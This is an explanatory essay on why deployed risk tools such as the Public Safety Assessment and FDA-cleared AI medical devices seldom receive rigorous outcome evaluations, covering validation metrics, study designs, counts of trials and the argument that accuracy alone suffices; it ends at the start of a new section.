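# Why deployed algorithmic risk tools rarely get rigorous outcome evaluations

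## What risk tools do and what an outcome evaluation measures

A risk tool is a statistical or machine-learned system that scores people or places by the chance of a future event, to inform a decision. Courts use risk tools to estimate how likely a person is to miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Child protection agencies, police forces, schools and hospitals use them to estimate the chance of the harms and failures they try to prevent. More than 60% of the US population lived in a jurisdiction where judges consulted a risk tool before trial, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found in *Man and Machine* that criminal justice tools mostly use older actuarial statistics and rarely use machine learning.

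Researchers study these tools in two ways. Validation checks whether a tool's scores predict the event in question. An outcome evaluation measures whether using the tool changes people's outcomes compared with not using it.

### From arrest record to decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used US pretrial tool. Soon after an arrest, a judge holds a short hearing to decide whether the person may go home while the case proceeds, and on what conditions. The PSA estimates three risks for the judge: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. It uses nine factors, all about age, the current charge or criminal history. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, publishes the points for each factor in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

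In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for theft while an earlier charge against him is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date last year. On the scale for missing court, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date, and these four points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. On the scale for a new arrest, he gets two points for being under 23, three for the pending charge, and one each for the conviction and the missed date, and these seven points convert to a score of 5. He also gets two points for violence, below the four that trigger the tool's "violence flag".

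A decision framework turns these scores into a recommended action. APPR's version is a grid, and each jurisdiction draws up its own. In Calaveras County, California, the Superior Court and probation department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* assigns release Level 2 to a defendant who scores 4 for missing court and 5 for new arrest. Under APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, Level 1 is release with no added conditions, and higher levels can include check-ins, curfews or electronic monitoring. APPR leaves detention out of the grid, reasoning that state and federal law determine whom a judge may detain. Dane County, Wisconsin, used a different framework, which recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", meaning release on a signed promise to return.

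The judge then decides and may ignore the recommendation. A Dane County judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and, in some cases, a defense lawyer's account of the person's job, family and years in the area, none of which enters the score (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

### Score, cutoff, base rate, AUC and calibration

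A week after his 23rd birthday, the same man would have two points fewer, which would give him a new-arrest score of 4 and place him in Level 1. Someone has to choose each cutoff, the value at which the recommended action changes.

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) compared PSA scores with court records for 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. The table shows its results beside the rates printed on the Calaveras grid.

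| Score for missing court | New Mexico cases | Appeared in court, New Mexico | Expected to appear, Calaveras grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,875 | 90.0% | 89% |
| 2 | 3,069 | 83.2% | 85% |
| 3 | 2,013 | 72.8% | 81% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 63.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 1,004 | 50.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 710 | 48.5% | 65% |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the event, here the roughly 24% of defendants who missed court. A forecaster who predicted that every defendant would appear would be right about 76% of the time without helping the judge, so researchers rarely rely on plain accuracy.

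If New Mexico treated a score of 5 or 6 as high risk, then by the rates in the table it would flag about a third of the people who went on to miss court, along with about 850 who appeared. Lowering the cutoff to 4 would flag about half of those who missed court, along with about 1,600 who appeared. Statistics can't determine which cutoff is better because the choice is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it, normative rather than empirical.

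The usual summary of predictive performance is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Suppose two defendants who missed court scored 5 and 3, and three who appeared scored 1, 2 and 4. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who appeared gives six pairs. The one who missed court has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The New Mexico AUC for missed court was 0.713, near the top of the range for pretrial tools.

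Calibration is a separate property, meaning that about 20% of people given a 20% risk should have the event. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. In the table, the PSA ranks New Mexico defendants fairly well, but a judge there who used the Calaveras percentages would expect 35% of people with a score of 6 to miss court, when the true figure was 51.5%. Few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Ranking can also be worse in some places than in others. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that the PSA predicted missed court poorly in that county, though it did a fair job of predicting new arrests.

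### Three questions about a tool

People often confuse three questions: whether the score predicts the event, whether it changes what the decision maker does, and whether that change improves results. Liu and colleagues use R for the predicted risk, D for the decision and Y for the outcome. Validation compares R with Y. It doesn't test whether a judge who sees R chooses a different D, or whether the different D leads to a better Y.

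The chain can break at either of the later links. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen job-center caseworkers a tool that suggested the best program for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good suggestions could do little to help anyone.

A tool can also be accurate and carefully followed and still do no good, because the recommended action does not work. Suppose the judge accepts Level 2 for the man in the example and orders monthly check-ins. APPR reports that studies of pretrial monitoring have not found that it reduces arrests, and that in two studies it did nothing for low-risk people or made their results worse. A person's risk is different from how much they would benefit from a measure such as monitoring. Let Y(1) be the person's outcome with the measure and Y(0) the outcome without it. A risk score estimates something close to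 Y(0), while the effect of the measure is Y(1) − Y(0). A defendant with a 50% chance of missing court, monitored or not, gains nothing from monitoring. Another defendant, whose chance falls from 30% to 15% with a text reminder, has a lower risk score but benefits much more. Liu and colleagues note that even a weak predictor might improve results, for instance by making decisions more consistent.

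The choice of outcome, Y, matters as much. A surrogate outcome is a measure used in place of the result that matters, such as alerts answered instead of deaths avoided. In the courts, rearrest serves as a surrogate for crime, although it also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. A surrogate can mislead a validation study as well as an outcome evaluation. One widely used health care tool predicted patients' future costs as a surrogate for their medical needs. It looked well calibrated across racial groups when checked against costs, but direct measures of health showed a large disparity. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had poorer access to care.

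### How studies estimate an effect

The easiest study compares results before and after a tool is introduced. Suppose a county adopts one and its rate of missed court dates falls from 30% to 24%. The tool may have caused the drop, but so may a new prosecutor, a change in whom police arrest, or a reminder service that began the same month, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Jurisdictions seldom introduce a risk tool without other changes, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* itself associates better results with using the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements."

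Difference-in-differences adds a comparison area. If the missed-court rate fell from 20% to 17% over the same period in a neighboring county without the tool, the estimated effect is (24 − 30) − (17 − 20), or a fall of 3 percentage points rather than 6. The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers usually check whether the counties moved together in earlier years. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that matching earlier trends are consistent with the assumption but do not establish it, since the trends can diverge after adoption. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental* (2025) stresses that the assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. The neighbor's 3-point fall was a 15% reduction. If the adopting county's rate would also have fallen by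 15% without the tool, it would have reached 25.5%, and the estimated effect shrinks to 1.5 points.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff in a score or a date. Defendants arrested shortly before and shortly after their 23rd birthdays are similar, but some are assigned different release levels. If their outcomes also differ, the release level is the likely reason. This inference requires that nothing else that matters changes at the cutoff and that nobody manipulates which side of it a case falls on. Manipulation is a real concern, because Liu and colleagues cite research in which child welfare caseworkers altered a tool's inputs to get the answer they wanted. The estimate also applies only to people near the cutoff, and it measures the effect of Level 2 against Level 1, not the effect of having the tool.

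In a randomized trial, chance decides which cases, workers or sites get the tool, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The Dane County trial of the PSA was simple to run. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the last digit was even. The early data suggested little overall effect on decisions. A trial also relies on assumptions. One is that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. Another is that the printout in one case does not affect other cases. This is less certain when the same judge hears cases with and without printouts and may apply a lesson from one to the next.

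### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A person in jail cannot miss court, so for everyone a judge detained, past records lack the outcome that a pretrial tool predicts. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The gap can be large. In Pierce County, 36% of the people booked into jail stayed there until trial, according to APPR's summary. Validation studies generally use only people who were released. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), from Harvard Law School's A2J Lab, counted failures among people released, and Severson and colleagues excluded anyone held throughout the case.

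Suppose that 100 defendants have the same score. A judge detains 40 and releases 60, of whom 12 miss court. The observed rate of missed court is 20%, but the rate for all 100 could be anything from 12%, if every detained person would have appeared, to 52%, if none would have. Applying the 20% rate to the detained defendants assumes that the judge chose them at random, which is probably false if the judge had read the police affidavit.

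Historical data can test a risk tool where it is stricter than people were, but mostly cannot where it is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved an applicant the model would have refused, but there was no loan to check when the officers had refused an applicant the model would have approved. This is a serious limit when a tool is meant to release more people.

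Some studies partly solve this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues, in a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, used courts' random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. The behavior of the additional defendants whom lenient judges released indicates how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to test a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

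A randomized trial can compare needless detentions with and without the tool, even though the total in each group stays unknown. Let the 100 defendants above be the group without the tool. In a second group of 100, the judge sees the tool's recommendation, detains 30 and releases 70, of whom 14 miss court. Because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same unknown number of people, N, who would miss court if released. In the first group, N − 12 of them are in jail, so the judge detained 40 − (N − 12), or 52 − N, people needlessly. In the second group, the same calculation gives 44 − N. N cancels when we subtract, so the tool led to eight fewer needless detentions. It also led to two more missed court dates. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) derives the general form of this result and shows that such a trial gives only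 a range for how a tool deciding without a judge would compare.

An evaluation needs to count both needless detentions and missed hearings. A tool that led judges to detain everyone would eliminate missed hearings, so it would look completely successful in a study that counted only those. Whether avoiding eight needless detentions is worth two missed hearings is a value judgment.

People disagree about how much of this evidence a tool needs before an institution relies on it. Some think accuracy is enough, because a score that predicts better than unaided judgment gives decision makers better information, and they can be trusted to use it. Others think the effects must be tested, because a score's accuracy is not enough to determine how people will use it or what will result. A third group thinks trials are the wrong test, because running one assumes that the goal, the measured outcome and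 the institution's right to decide about people in this way are justified, and those assumptions most need defending.

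## How few deployed tools have been tested for their effects

In 2018 Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, reviewed the research on criminal justice risk tools in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Validation studies were common, but Stevenson found only two rigorous third-party studies that compared outcomes with and without a tool.

The count has grown slowly. Stevenson added a study of Kentucky in the same paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined Virginia, and the Dane County trial of the PSA followed. These bring the total to at least five. Including weaker designs would add many more studies, but much of that work is poor.

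### Medical devices with a trial behind them

A better count is possible in medicine because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorized. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of all 1,357 devices authorized by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which is a study that follows patients forward in time and is listed in a public register. Twelve devices had a peer-reviewed paper from such a trial. Three (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centered, such as death, major illness, readmission or ability to carry out daily activities.

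"Trial" is a loose term here, since about 62% of the 34 studies were observational, meaning that the researchers did not assign anyone to use the device or go without it. The paper's table lists four as retrospective. In 28, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, which makes them closer to validation than to outcome evaluation, and three more measured processes such as workflow. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people. The three patient-centered trials did not necessarily show a benefit, because the team classified trials by their declared main outcome and included some that had not yet reported results.

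Radiology lowers the overall percentage because it accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. The other 298 devices have 31 trials between them, a rate of about 10%. Much radiology software cleans up or interprets images and doesn't score anyone's future risk, so the 2.5% figure for all AI devices is only a rough guide to risk tools.

The team's software searched the FDA's public summaries of cleared devices for registration numbers issued by ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US trial register. It then searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for articles with those numbers. A separate automated search paired device and manufacturer names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission."

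This method can miss studies. A device's summary dates from its clearance, so it can't list a trial that began later, and a company has little reason to mention a trial that a university ran. The search can also miss a paper that leaves out the registration number or uses an older name for the software. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not open every summary in full, did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and could not see research that manufacturers keep private.

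Trials outside the US seem especially easy to miss. The team's table of locations has no trial run in just one country outside the US, although it lists one location as unknown. Yet their reference list includes MASAI, a large Swedish randomized trial of mammography screening that used Transpara, an AI system with FDA clearance.

The figures of 34 and three are therefore minimums, but even a large undercount wouldn't change the general finding. If the search missed nine out of every ten trials with patient-centered outcomes, the true number of devices with one would be about 30, or 2.2% of the total. The census can't show whether AI devices are tested less often than other medical devices, because it had no comparison group. It attributes the shortage of trials to incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running them.

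An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), reached similar numbers directly from the FDA's summaries of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Six summaries reported data from a randomized trial, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival or vital signs. The paper gives the six as 1.6%, which is their share of the 368 summaries that named a study design. They are 0.9% of all 691. The other 323 summaries named no design, so some of those devices may have had better evidence than their summaries disclosed.

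Both teams relied heavily on FDA summaries, so their agreement can't show that few trials exist elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also searched two indexes of published research for each device's name and found at least one peer-reviewed paper on the performance of 272 devices, or 39%. That is far more than the census's 12, because Lin and colleagues accepted any paper that analyzed performance, whether or not it reported a registered trial. A buyer can therefore often find a published paper about a device, but rarely a study of whether it helped patients.

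### Randomized trials of medical AI

Researchers who start from published trials of any product, wherever it is sold, get larger totals. Olsen's *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* reported on a review that found 41 randomized trials in a search up to October 2021. Healthcare Dive covered a separate review that found 39 among 11,839 articles on AI. Later general reviews counted 65 and then 84.

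These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each team defined AI, clinical use and relevant outcomes differently. The 41-trial review, for instance, left out tools that affected only workflow. One of the newest broad reviews, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (October 2026), includes 54 randomized trials, fewer than the 84 mentioned earlier. Those trials were published between 2017 and 2025 and selected for their clinical and organizational outcomes. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (July 2026) includes 84 trials as well, but a different set, all of which measured the clinical outcomes of AI-based digital health products.

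Reviews of single fields suggest that each has few trials. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, screened 11,711 records and found 19 published trials and 21 trial protocols. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a 2026 review, covers 31 trials with about 1.69 million patients in total. The average of more than 50,000 patients per trial is enough in principle to detect effects on uncommon events such as deaths. These totals cannot be added together because the same trial may appear in several reviews.

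Trials of AI are clearly becoming more common, although it is unclear how common they are. According to *Beyond the Growth*, a 2025 analysis of trial registers, researchers registered an average of 10 AI-related trials a year from 2017 to 2019 and 96 a year from 2020 to 2024. Growth has been even faster for generative AI, which produces text or images. A review in late 2024 found only five published randomized trials of large language models in medicine. By October 2026, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* covered 73 trials, nearly all of them tests of such models. These trials were mostly small, with a median of 100 participants, and language models that draft text or answer questions are not risk tools.

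*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, from March 2026, identified 6,188 studies of AI models for clinical decision support, of which 510 included validation in real clinical settings. The yearly number of studies with such validation rose from one in 2000 to 140 in 2023. This kind of validation doesn't require a comparison with patients whose doctors didn't have the model.

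A rise in registrations also overstates the rise in usable evidence, because many trials finish without reporting results. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, a 2025 study, found 33 completed US trials of AI in cancer care that had assigned patients or clinicians to an intervention. Eight had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and 14 had a paper listed there.

It is also unclear whether the share of tools with a trial is rising. The number of AI devices in the two FDA studies rose from 691 in July 2023 to 1,357 in December 2025, so the number of trials could have nearly doubled over the same period without raising the share.

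### What hospitals check for themselves

Many of the risk scores that hospitals use come with their electronic health record software and do not appear on the FDA's list. The best information on these scores comes from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. ASTP/ONC, the US government's health information technology office, analyzed the answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record system, and 80% of those hospitals got at least some of it from the company that supplied the system.

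The survey asked users what share of their models someone had evaluated on the hospital's or health system's own data.

| Type of check | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | Not asked |

The survey behind these figures gave hospitals no way to report whether they had studied patient outcomes, so a hospital could truthfully tick every box without knowing whether any patient had benefited. Only about 3% of hospitals reported no accuracy checks at all, and another 15% answered "don't know", but the accuracy option gave sensitivity and specificity as examples. The bias option gave equal rates of false alarms across groups of patients as an example. "Post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" could mean a careful comparison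 of deaths with and without the tool, or a monthly count of alerts.

The choice of threshold also explains why published summaries of the survey seem to disagree. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy locally in 2023, and 44% had checked for bias. Those figures are close to ASTP/ONC's for hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models. Counting hospitals that had evaluated at least a few models would raise the figures to 80% and 73%.

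In 2024, 76% of hospitals in larger systems had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. All these numbers are self-reported, usually by a hospital's chief information officer, and only 51% of hospitals responded. ASTP/ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size and ownership, but weighting can't correct for any tendency of better-organized hospitals to respond more often. The American Hospital Association (2026) has asked hospitals about local evaluation again and now asks separately about generative AI.

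The PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* (2026) reports that researchers have built many good tools for predicting disease, but very few have reached general practice in Britain, and nobody has systematically evaluated those that have. The research drew on literature reviews, a workshop, and meetings with regulators, the health service and software suppliers.

### Why government tools have no such percentage

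No one can calculate even a flawed equivalent of the 2.5% for courts, child protection agencies, police forces and schools, because no complete register of their risk tools exists. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but these don't cover the state courts, counties, police departments and school districts that use most of the risk tools. An inventory of AI may also leave out a tool like the PSA, which doesn't use machine learning.

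Even with a full register, researchers would have to decide what counts as one tool. The FDA gives every device a submission number, but the PSA has a single scoring method and many local decision frameworks. The Dane County trial tested it with only one of those frameworks. If the scoring method counts as the tool, that trial is enough to class the PSA as tested everywhere, but if each jurisdiction's use of it counts separately, the trial covers only one county. The percentage of tools tested could therefore be high or close to zero on the same evidence.

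The evaluations are also hard to count. A police force or court generally has no duty to register a study before it starts, and the final report may appear only on a county website or go unpublished. Stevenson, who knew the field, found two studies in 2018, and a more thorough search might have turned up others. The claim that evaluations are rare is therefore an informed guess outside medicine. For FDA-authorized devices, it rests on a count that is probably too low, though the number would still be small after a generous correction.

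## The view that proven accuracy is enough

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that courts and parole boards normally adopt risk tools because they believe the tools predict reoffending better than judges do. A judge who sends a defendant home is also making a forecast, and usually nobody has checked how often that judge's forecasts are right. If a formula forecasts better, a judge who uses it should jail fewer people needlessly and release fewer who will miss court. An institution that demands a trial of the formula before adopting it is then applying a standard that its existing practice never met.

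### Formulas against experts

Evidence that formulas predict at least as well as experts is old and unusually consistent. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 3,000 parolees by counting favorable and unfavorable factors from a list of 21, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

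In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did at least as well in all but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie. By 1996 there were 136 studies, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl counted a win only where the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula won 64, the experts won 8, and 64 were ties. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Formulas are also cheaper, which favors them even in a tie. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

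Experts reply that they notice things a formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who, according to an equation, has an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday, but who has just broken a leg. Anyone should overrule that equation, but parole boards and doctors seldom have a fact so certain or so decisive. An expert whose disagreements with a formula were mostly right would be more accurate overall, since the two score the same when they agree. Experts generally aren't more accurate, so Grove and Meehl conclude that their overrides tend to be wrong, though a few good ones may be hidden among the careless ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this more directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* and found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

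The evidence on crime favors formulas less clearly. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), laypeople recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. They learned after each guess whether they had been right, which no judge does, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in experiments without such feedback. But they also note that in Dane County the PSA's recommendations alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did. So even if formulas generally predict better than people, a particular formula may not predict better than a particular group of judges.

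The step from prediction to decision is a harder problem. Some clinicians told Meehl that their job was to change behavior, not to predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. They are right, but that prediction is about the treatment's effect, which a risk score doesn't estimate. Their meta-analysis compared accuracy, so it can't show whether patients or parolees fared better when somebody used the formula.

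### Simulating bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to close that gap by estimating what better predictions would achieve. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. New York is a good place for this test because state law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court, so judges should be basing their decisions on the same risk the model predicts.

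The judges could have ranked defendants by risk much more accurately. They jailed about 10% of the defendants whose risk was close to zero, and released nearly half of one group whose risk was about 80%. Strict judges jailed additional people from every level of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how comparing lenient and strict judges makes up for the missing outcomes of people in jail. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. Cases are assigned more or less at random, so the two judges' defendants are similar, and the strict judge's ten extra detentions prevented about three missed court dates. Suppose the model then picks ten people to detain from the 90 the lenient judge released. Because all ten were released, the records show whether each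 one missed court. If six did, detaining the model's ten would have prevented twice as many missed dates as the strict judge's ten extra detentions.

This comparison requires almost no guesswork, but it covers only detentions added to those a lenient judge ordered. The full simulation re-sorts everyone, so it also depends on the researchers' assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

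A court can use a better risk ranking to reduce crime or jailing, but it can't get the full reduction in both. Suppose a defendant with a 5% risk of missing court is in jail and one with an 80% risk is at home. Swapping them leaves the number in jail unchanged and cuts the expected number of missed court dates by 0.75. Across the city, re-ranking of this kind reduced crime by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate. Releasing low-risk people until crime returned to its old level instead reduced jailing by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, although Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category, including violent crime, and could obtain them while narrowing racial disparities.

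Both figures assume that every judge follows the model in every case. They also depend on what judges are trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about judges' aims. He found that letting the model make only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes clearly improved on judges deciding alone, while letting it make every decision could be better or worse, depending on how one valued the outcomes.

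### Delay, cheap checks and harmless advice

If the simulated gains are even roughly right, waiting for a trial means jailing people who could have been released. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) provides figures for estimating how many. Ludwig's research center had helped New York City replace its old pretrial tool, and the new one went into use in 2019. The paper assumes 20,000 bail hearings a year, half of which would end in detention. In the simulation, an algorithm could avoid about 40% of those detentions. To allow for judges who don't follow it, the economists assumed a quarter of that gain, or 1,000 fewer detentions a year. At that rate, a city that waited three years for trial results would jail 3,000 people unnecessarily. An average jail stay lasts 115 days at about $1,500 a day, but emptying one cell saves only about a fifth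 of the average cost, so each stay avoided saves $34,500. The total savings are $34.5 million a year, against a generous estimate of $4 million to build the tool.

The weakness in this argument is that the harm from delay is only as certain as the tool's benefit. The 1,000 detentions come from a simulation and an assumed discount, not from a count of what judges did. Waiting would do no harm if judges ignored the new tool, and it would help if the tool led them to jail more people. The formal evaluation was still in progress when Ludwig and colleagues wrote, and they present their figures as a reason for more research and careful testing, not for immediate expansion. A trial also need not delay the tool for everyone. If New York had withheld it from a random half of cases for one year, the delay would have led to 500 detentions on these figures.

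Validation, by contrast, takes little work. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic worried about importing a formula from elsewhere could have a trainee or a clerk count the formula's correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred cases. The clinic could repeat the check whenever its patients changed. They find it odd that clinicians who have never checked their own predictions call it unethical to use an imported formula without local validation. The check is harder in court, because a clerk can't score a prediction about someone who stayed in jail.

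Defenders of a tool can add that it only informs a professional, who can disregard an implausible score. The FDA shows a similar tolerance for modest additions to existing care when it clears devices equivalent to ones already on sale, usually without a trial. But if advice is safe because people can ignore it, it may do no good for the same reason. It can also be hard to ignore. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because it protected judges from blame if a release went wrong.

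### Estimating benefit with a decision curve

Medical researchers have a more formal way to get from accuracy to usefulness without a trial. Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and a colleague introduced in 2006, asks how sure a doctor would need to be before acting. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold probability of 10%. For that doctor, nine unnecessary biopsies exactly offset one cancer found. With p as the threshold and n as the number of patients, the formula is:

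Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)) / n

In one hypothetical study, 10 of every 100 men have a dangerous cancer. A further test catches four of them and wrongly flags nine healthy or low-risk men. If each unnecessary biopsy counts as one-ninth of a cancer found, the test's net benefit is 4 − 9 × 1/9, or 3 per 100 men, which is as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone gives 10 − 90 × 1/9, or zero, the same as biopsying no one. The decision curve repeats this calculation across all the thresholds a reasonable doctor might hold, and a tool is worth using if it has the highest net benefit across that range.

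Net benefit, the measure used in decision curve analysis, improves on the AUC. *Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 paper on the method's statistics, cites two models for predicting prostate cancer, one with an AUC of 0.67 and the other 0.61. The first ranked patients better but was somewhat miscalibrated, and neither the AUC nor calibration alone is enough to choose between them. Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. Decision curve analysis has spread quickly. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* counts more than 3,400 results for the term in a medical index in 2022 alone.

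It still takes the treatment's effect as given. Vickers and colleagues explain that the risk threshold for treatment depends on that effect. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. The benefit equals the harm for a patient whose risk is 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. If it cut risk by only a hundredth, the threshold would be 100%, and no score could justify prescribing it.

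Suppose a court considers a 40% risk of a missed date enough to justify monthly check-ins. In the New Mexico bail figures, scores of 5 and 6 exceed that level, and they cover about 870 people who missed court and 850 who appeared. At a 40% threshold, the net benefit formula subtracts two-thirds of the number wrongly flagged from the number rightly flagged, which comes to about 2.8 per 100 defendants. The result is the same whether check-ins bring all of those people to court or none of them. The court must already know that check-ins work to choose the 40% threshold.

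### New places and real judges

Risk tools often become less accurate when they are used in a new place. Researchers found, for instance, that a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse at an outside hospital than its seller, Epic, had reported. For sentencing tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 even among studies of more than 500 people, and they judge the evidence too weak to predict how any tool would perform outside the place where it was studied. More encouragingly, Ludwig and colleagues mention that the best predictors of police misconduct in Chicago were also the best in New York, but they agree that little is known about how well such tools work in new places.

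A defender of the accuracy view can accept this objection and ask for more validation. Grove and Meehl point out that a formula with a 20% lead over clinicians can lose half of that lead in a new clinic and still be ahead. If the loss is larger, a local validation study should reveal it.

More validation can't establish how judges will respond to a tool. The New York simulation replaced the judge, while nearly every court tool only advises one. The finding that 90% of judges made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it shows how much a court might gain if they stopped, but it also shows that judges do override the algorithm. Compliance can also change after a tool is adopted. In Kentucky, judges gradually drifted back toward their earlier habits. A discount for this behavior, such as the one-quarter that Ludwig and colleagues applied, is a guess, and they acknowledge that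 advice could have no effect or even make decisions worse by distracting people from what they do well.

### When accuracy would be enough

Accuracy would be enough if the recommended action were known to work for the people with the highest scores and the decision maker were certain to take it. The bail simulation meets the first condition as few other uses can. Jail reliably stops a person from missing court, so a defendant's risk of missing court also measures the benefit of detention, leaving aside its effects on the person's job or later conduct. When the action is a check-in, a home visit or a tutoring program, a person's risk does not measure how much the action would help.

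Workplace safety inspections in the US come closer to meeting both conditions. The federal safety agency already picks sites by a rule, based on injuries in recent years, so it could adopt a better rule without persuading anyone to take advice. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that inspecting the sites with the highest predicted risk would prevent at least 15,934 serious injuries. Choosing sites by the predicted effect of an inspection would prevent 16,524, so ranking by risk alone achieves about 96% of that reduction. That comparison required separate estimates of how inspections affect injuries.

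## The view that the effect of using a tool must be tested

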